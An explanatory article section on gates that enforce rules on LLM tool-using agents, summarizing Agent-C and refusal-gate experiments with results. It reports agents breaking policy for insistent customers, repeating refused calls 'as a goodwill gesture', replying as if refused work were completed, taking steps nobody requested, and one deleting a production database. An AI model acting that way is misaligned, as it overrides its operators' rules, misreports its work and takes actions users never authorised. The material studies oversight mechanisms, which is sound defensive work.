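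### Checking a call as the model writes it

A gate on the tool sees a call only when it is complete. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which steps in while the model is still producing it. A language model writes a fragment of a word at a time, choosing each from many candidates with different probabilities, so software that controls the choice can make it go back and write something else. Agent-C works like this:

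1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need, such as which customer an order belongs to.
3. It adds the proposed call to the list of earlier calls, and translates the list and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A solver, a program that works out whether a formula can be true, determines whether the job could still end with every rule satisfied.
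5. If it could, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and makes the same wording less likely on the next try. After a set number of tries it records an error, which the model sees at its next step.

One rule for an online shop lets the agent read an order only if it has already found the customer's account and the order belongs to that customer. The second condition does the same job as the arguments in a capability token.

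Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, three times each, with several models. With Agent-C, every run followed every rule. The table shows how often the agents followed the rules without it, and how often they completed a task without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Kept the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules with Agent-C |
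|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

An agent that made a forbidden refund scored nothing for that task even if everything else was right. The increases therefore mean that some runs that would have broken a rule succeeded legitimately instead. The gains for Sonnet and GPT-5 are small, but enforcing the rules did not lower their scores. Another test used 17 new retail tasks in which the user tried to obtain something the policy forbade. Sonnet did what the user wanted in about five of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

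Going back a few words requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not provide in full. For their models, Agent-C throws away the whole call and asks again. In a comparison on a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, the agent followed every rule with both methods. But asking again wasted about 14 times as much text on the retail tasks, and the agent completed 36.5% of them instead of 42.1%. Checking a call as the model writes it is therefore more efficient, but it does not enforce the rules more strictly. The tool would still need a gate if anything else could call it, because Agent-C checks only the calls that pass through it. The checking also takes time. An average task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds, compared with 333 without any rules.

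Agent-C has two limits that trapped keys do not. It assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, so it does not cover cases like the maintenance script that turned writes back on in the database example. It is also weaker at enforcing a step that must come later. A rule can require an agent to close every file it opens, but if the agent stops without closing one, Agent-C can only mark the session as having ended in error. The proof that sessions follow the rules covers only those that end normally. An exchange box is stronger here because it keeps the isolator keys until the last door key is returned.

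### What refusals do to the rest of the task

Whether refusals help depends on how often the agent would otherwise go wrong. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this on a simulated airline's booking tools. The model running the agent turned the airline's policy document into 16 rules, and a gate in front of the tools refused any change that broke one. Most of the rules concern eligibility, such as who may cancel a ticket, rather than order, but the agent gets the same kind of refusal either way.

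With Qwen3-235B, the gate refused 33 calls over 100 runs, and the share of tasks completed rose from 39% to 54% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 4 to 26 percentage points). With Qwen3.6-35B, which seldom tried anything forbidden, the gate refused 12 calls in 200 runs, and completed tasks went from 73.0% to 75.5%, not a clear change. That model's mistakes were mostly wrong details in permitted calls, such as the wrong flight, which eligibility rules can't catch.

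The researchers also tried a softer version, in which the software rejected a forbidden call the first time with an explanation but carried it out if the agent repeated it. Qwen3-235B received 30 such notices and repeated the call nine times, and eight of those calls still broke the rule. In one case the simulated customer said a colleague had already promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead "as a goodwill gesture". People mostly bypass locks to save time, but this agent usually did so because a customer kept insisting.

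The agent also has to receive a refusal before the user reads its reply. In another of their tests, the agent managed a project through conversation and carried out a step by writing a line with the right codes in its reply. The gate then recorded or refused the step, but the agent received a refusal only at the next turn, after the user had read the reply. In 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, that reply looked like a report of completed work. When the agent received the refusal immediately and could rewrite the reply, none of 89 replies looked like that, and the agent completed as many projects as before.

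An agent can follow the enforced order and still do something nobody asked for. When Zhang, Kweon and Han gave the agents real tools, Qwen3.6-35B worked through 50 projects of ten steps each behind a gate that tracked which steps were done, cancelled or still waiting for others. The gate refused 63 calls over 29 turns, and in 22 of those turns the agent tried again. Sixty-two of the refusals were for repeating a finished step, and none was for taking a step too early. When the user asked for a step whose prerequisites were missing, the agent carried out the prerequisites and then the step. For example, if asked to place an order before anyone had chosen a supplier, it might choose one. The gate allowed these calls because they were in the right sequence, and the agents made 36 such mistakes. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user had not requested eliminated them. The share of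 projects completed without error rose from 88% to 96%, although with only 50 projects that difference could be chance.

The stricter gate depends on identifying which step the user means, and in these tests a language model did that. In the conversation test, the model identified the right step every time when requests used standard wording, and about 98% of the time when another model reworded them. The share of projects completed without error fell from 100% to 78%, because one wrong reading among dozens of turns can spoil a project.

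Errors in the gate's own record do similar damage. The researchers deliberately introduced errors, such as marking an unfinished step as done. With an average of less than one error per project, success fell from 98% to 72%. Most of the harm came from the agent trusting the record and skipping a step it still had to do. The gate also kept a separate append-only log of completed steps. Rebuilding the record from that log would have corrected 146 of the 148 decisions that the errors changed at the two lowest error rates. This is a good reason for a ledger to keep its history, not just the latest status.

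### Gates that check a record

These gates all check a record instead of giving the agent a token to carry. The gate at the simulated bank looks for a successful verification in the record of the conversation, Agent-C checks its list of earlier calls, and the project gate looks up the status of each step. This is like a machine door that can look up whether the isolator is open, with no key involved. CapLease's comparison with a plain server ledger already suggested that most of the benefit comes from the record.

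The results on refusals should still apply to tokens. A refusal for a missing token gives the agent much the same information as a refusal for a missing entry in a record, and in both cases it has to go back and do the earlier step. The studies cannot show whether agents handle tokens well. An agent would have to keep the right token through a long job and present it with the right call, and Li's models sometimes changed an idempotency key when they retried a request. Software around the model could avoid this problem by attaching tokens automatically, but none of these experiments tested that either. AgentCap uses real tokens, but its tests measured resistance to attacks.

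A check on a record can also allow more than a single-use token would. At the simulated bank, one verification permits every write for the rest of the conversation, and the agents made about five writes per task. When an Agent-C rule requires one call before another, any earlier matching call satisfies it. Only the project gate limited how often an agent could take a step, and nearly all of its refusals were for repeated steps.

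The experiments also gave agents no way round the gate. Qwen3.6-35B tried again after most of the gate's refusals, but it had no command line or stray password to use, unlike the agent that deleted the production database on Railway. A more informative experiment would run the same tasks with a record check, with tokens, and with both. It would give the agent a command line, let a second process change the data halfway through, and count completed tasks, lost tokens and attempts to get round the gate.
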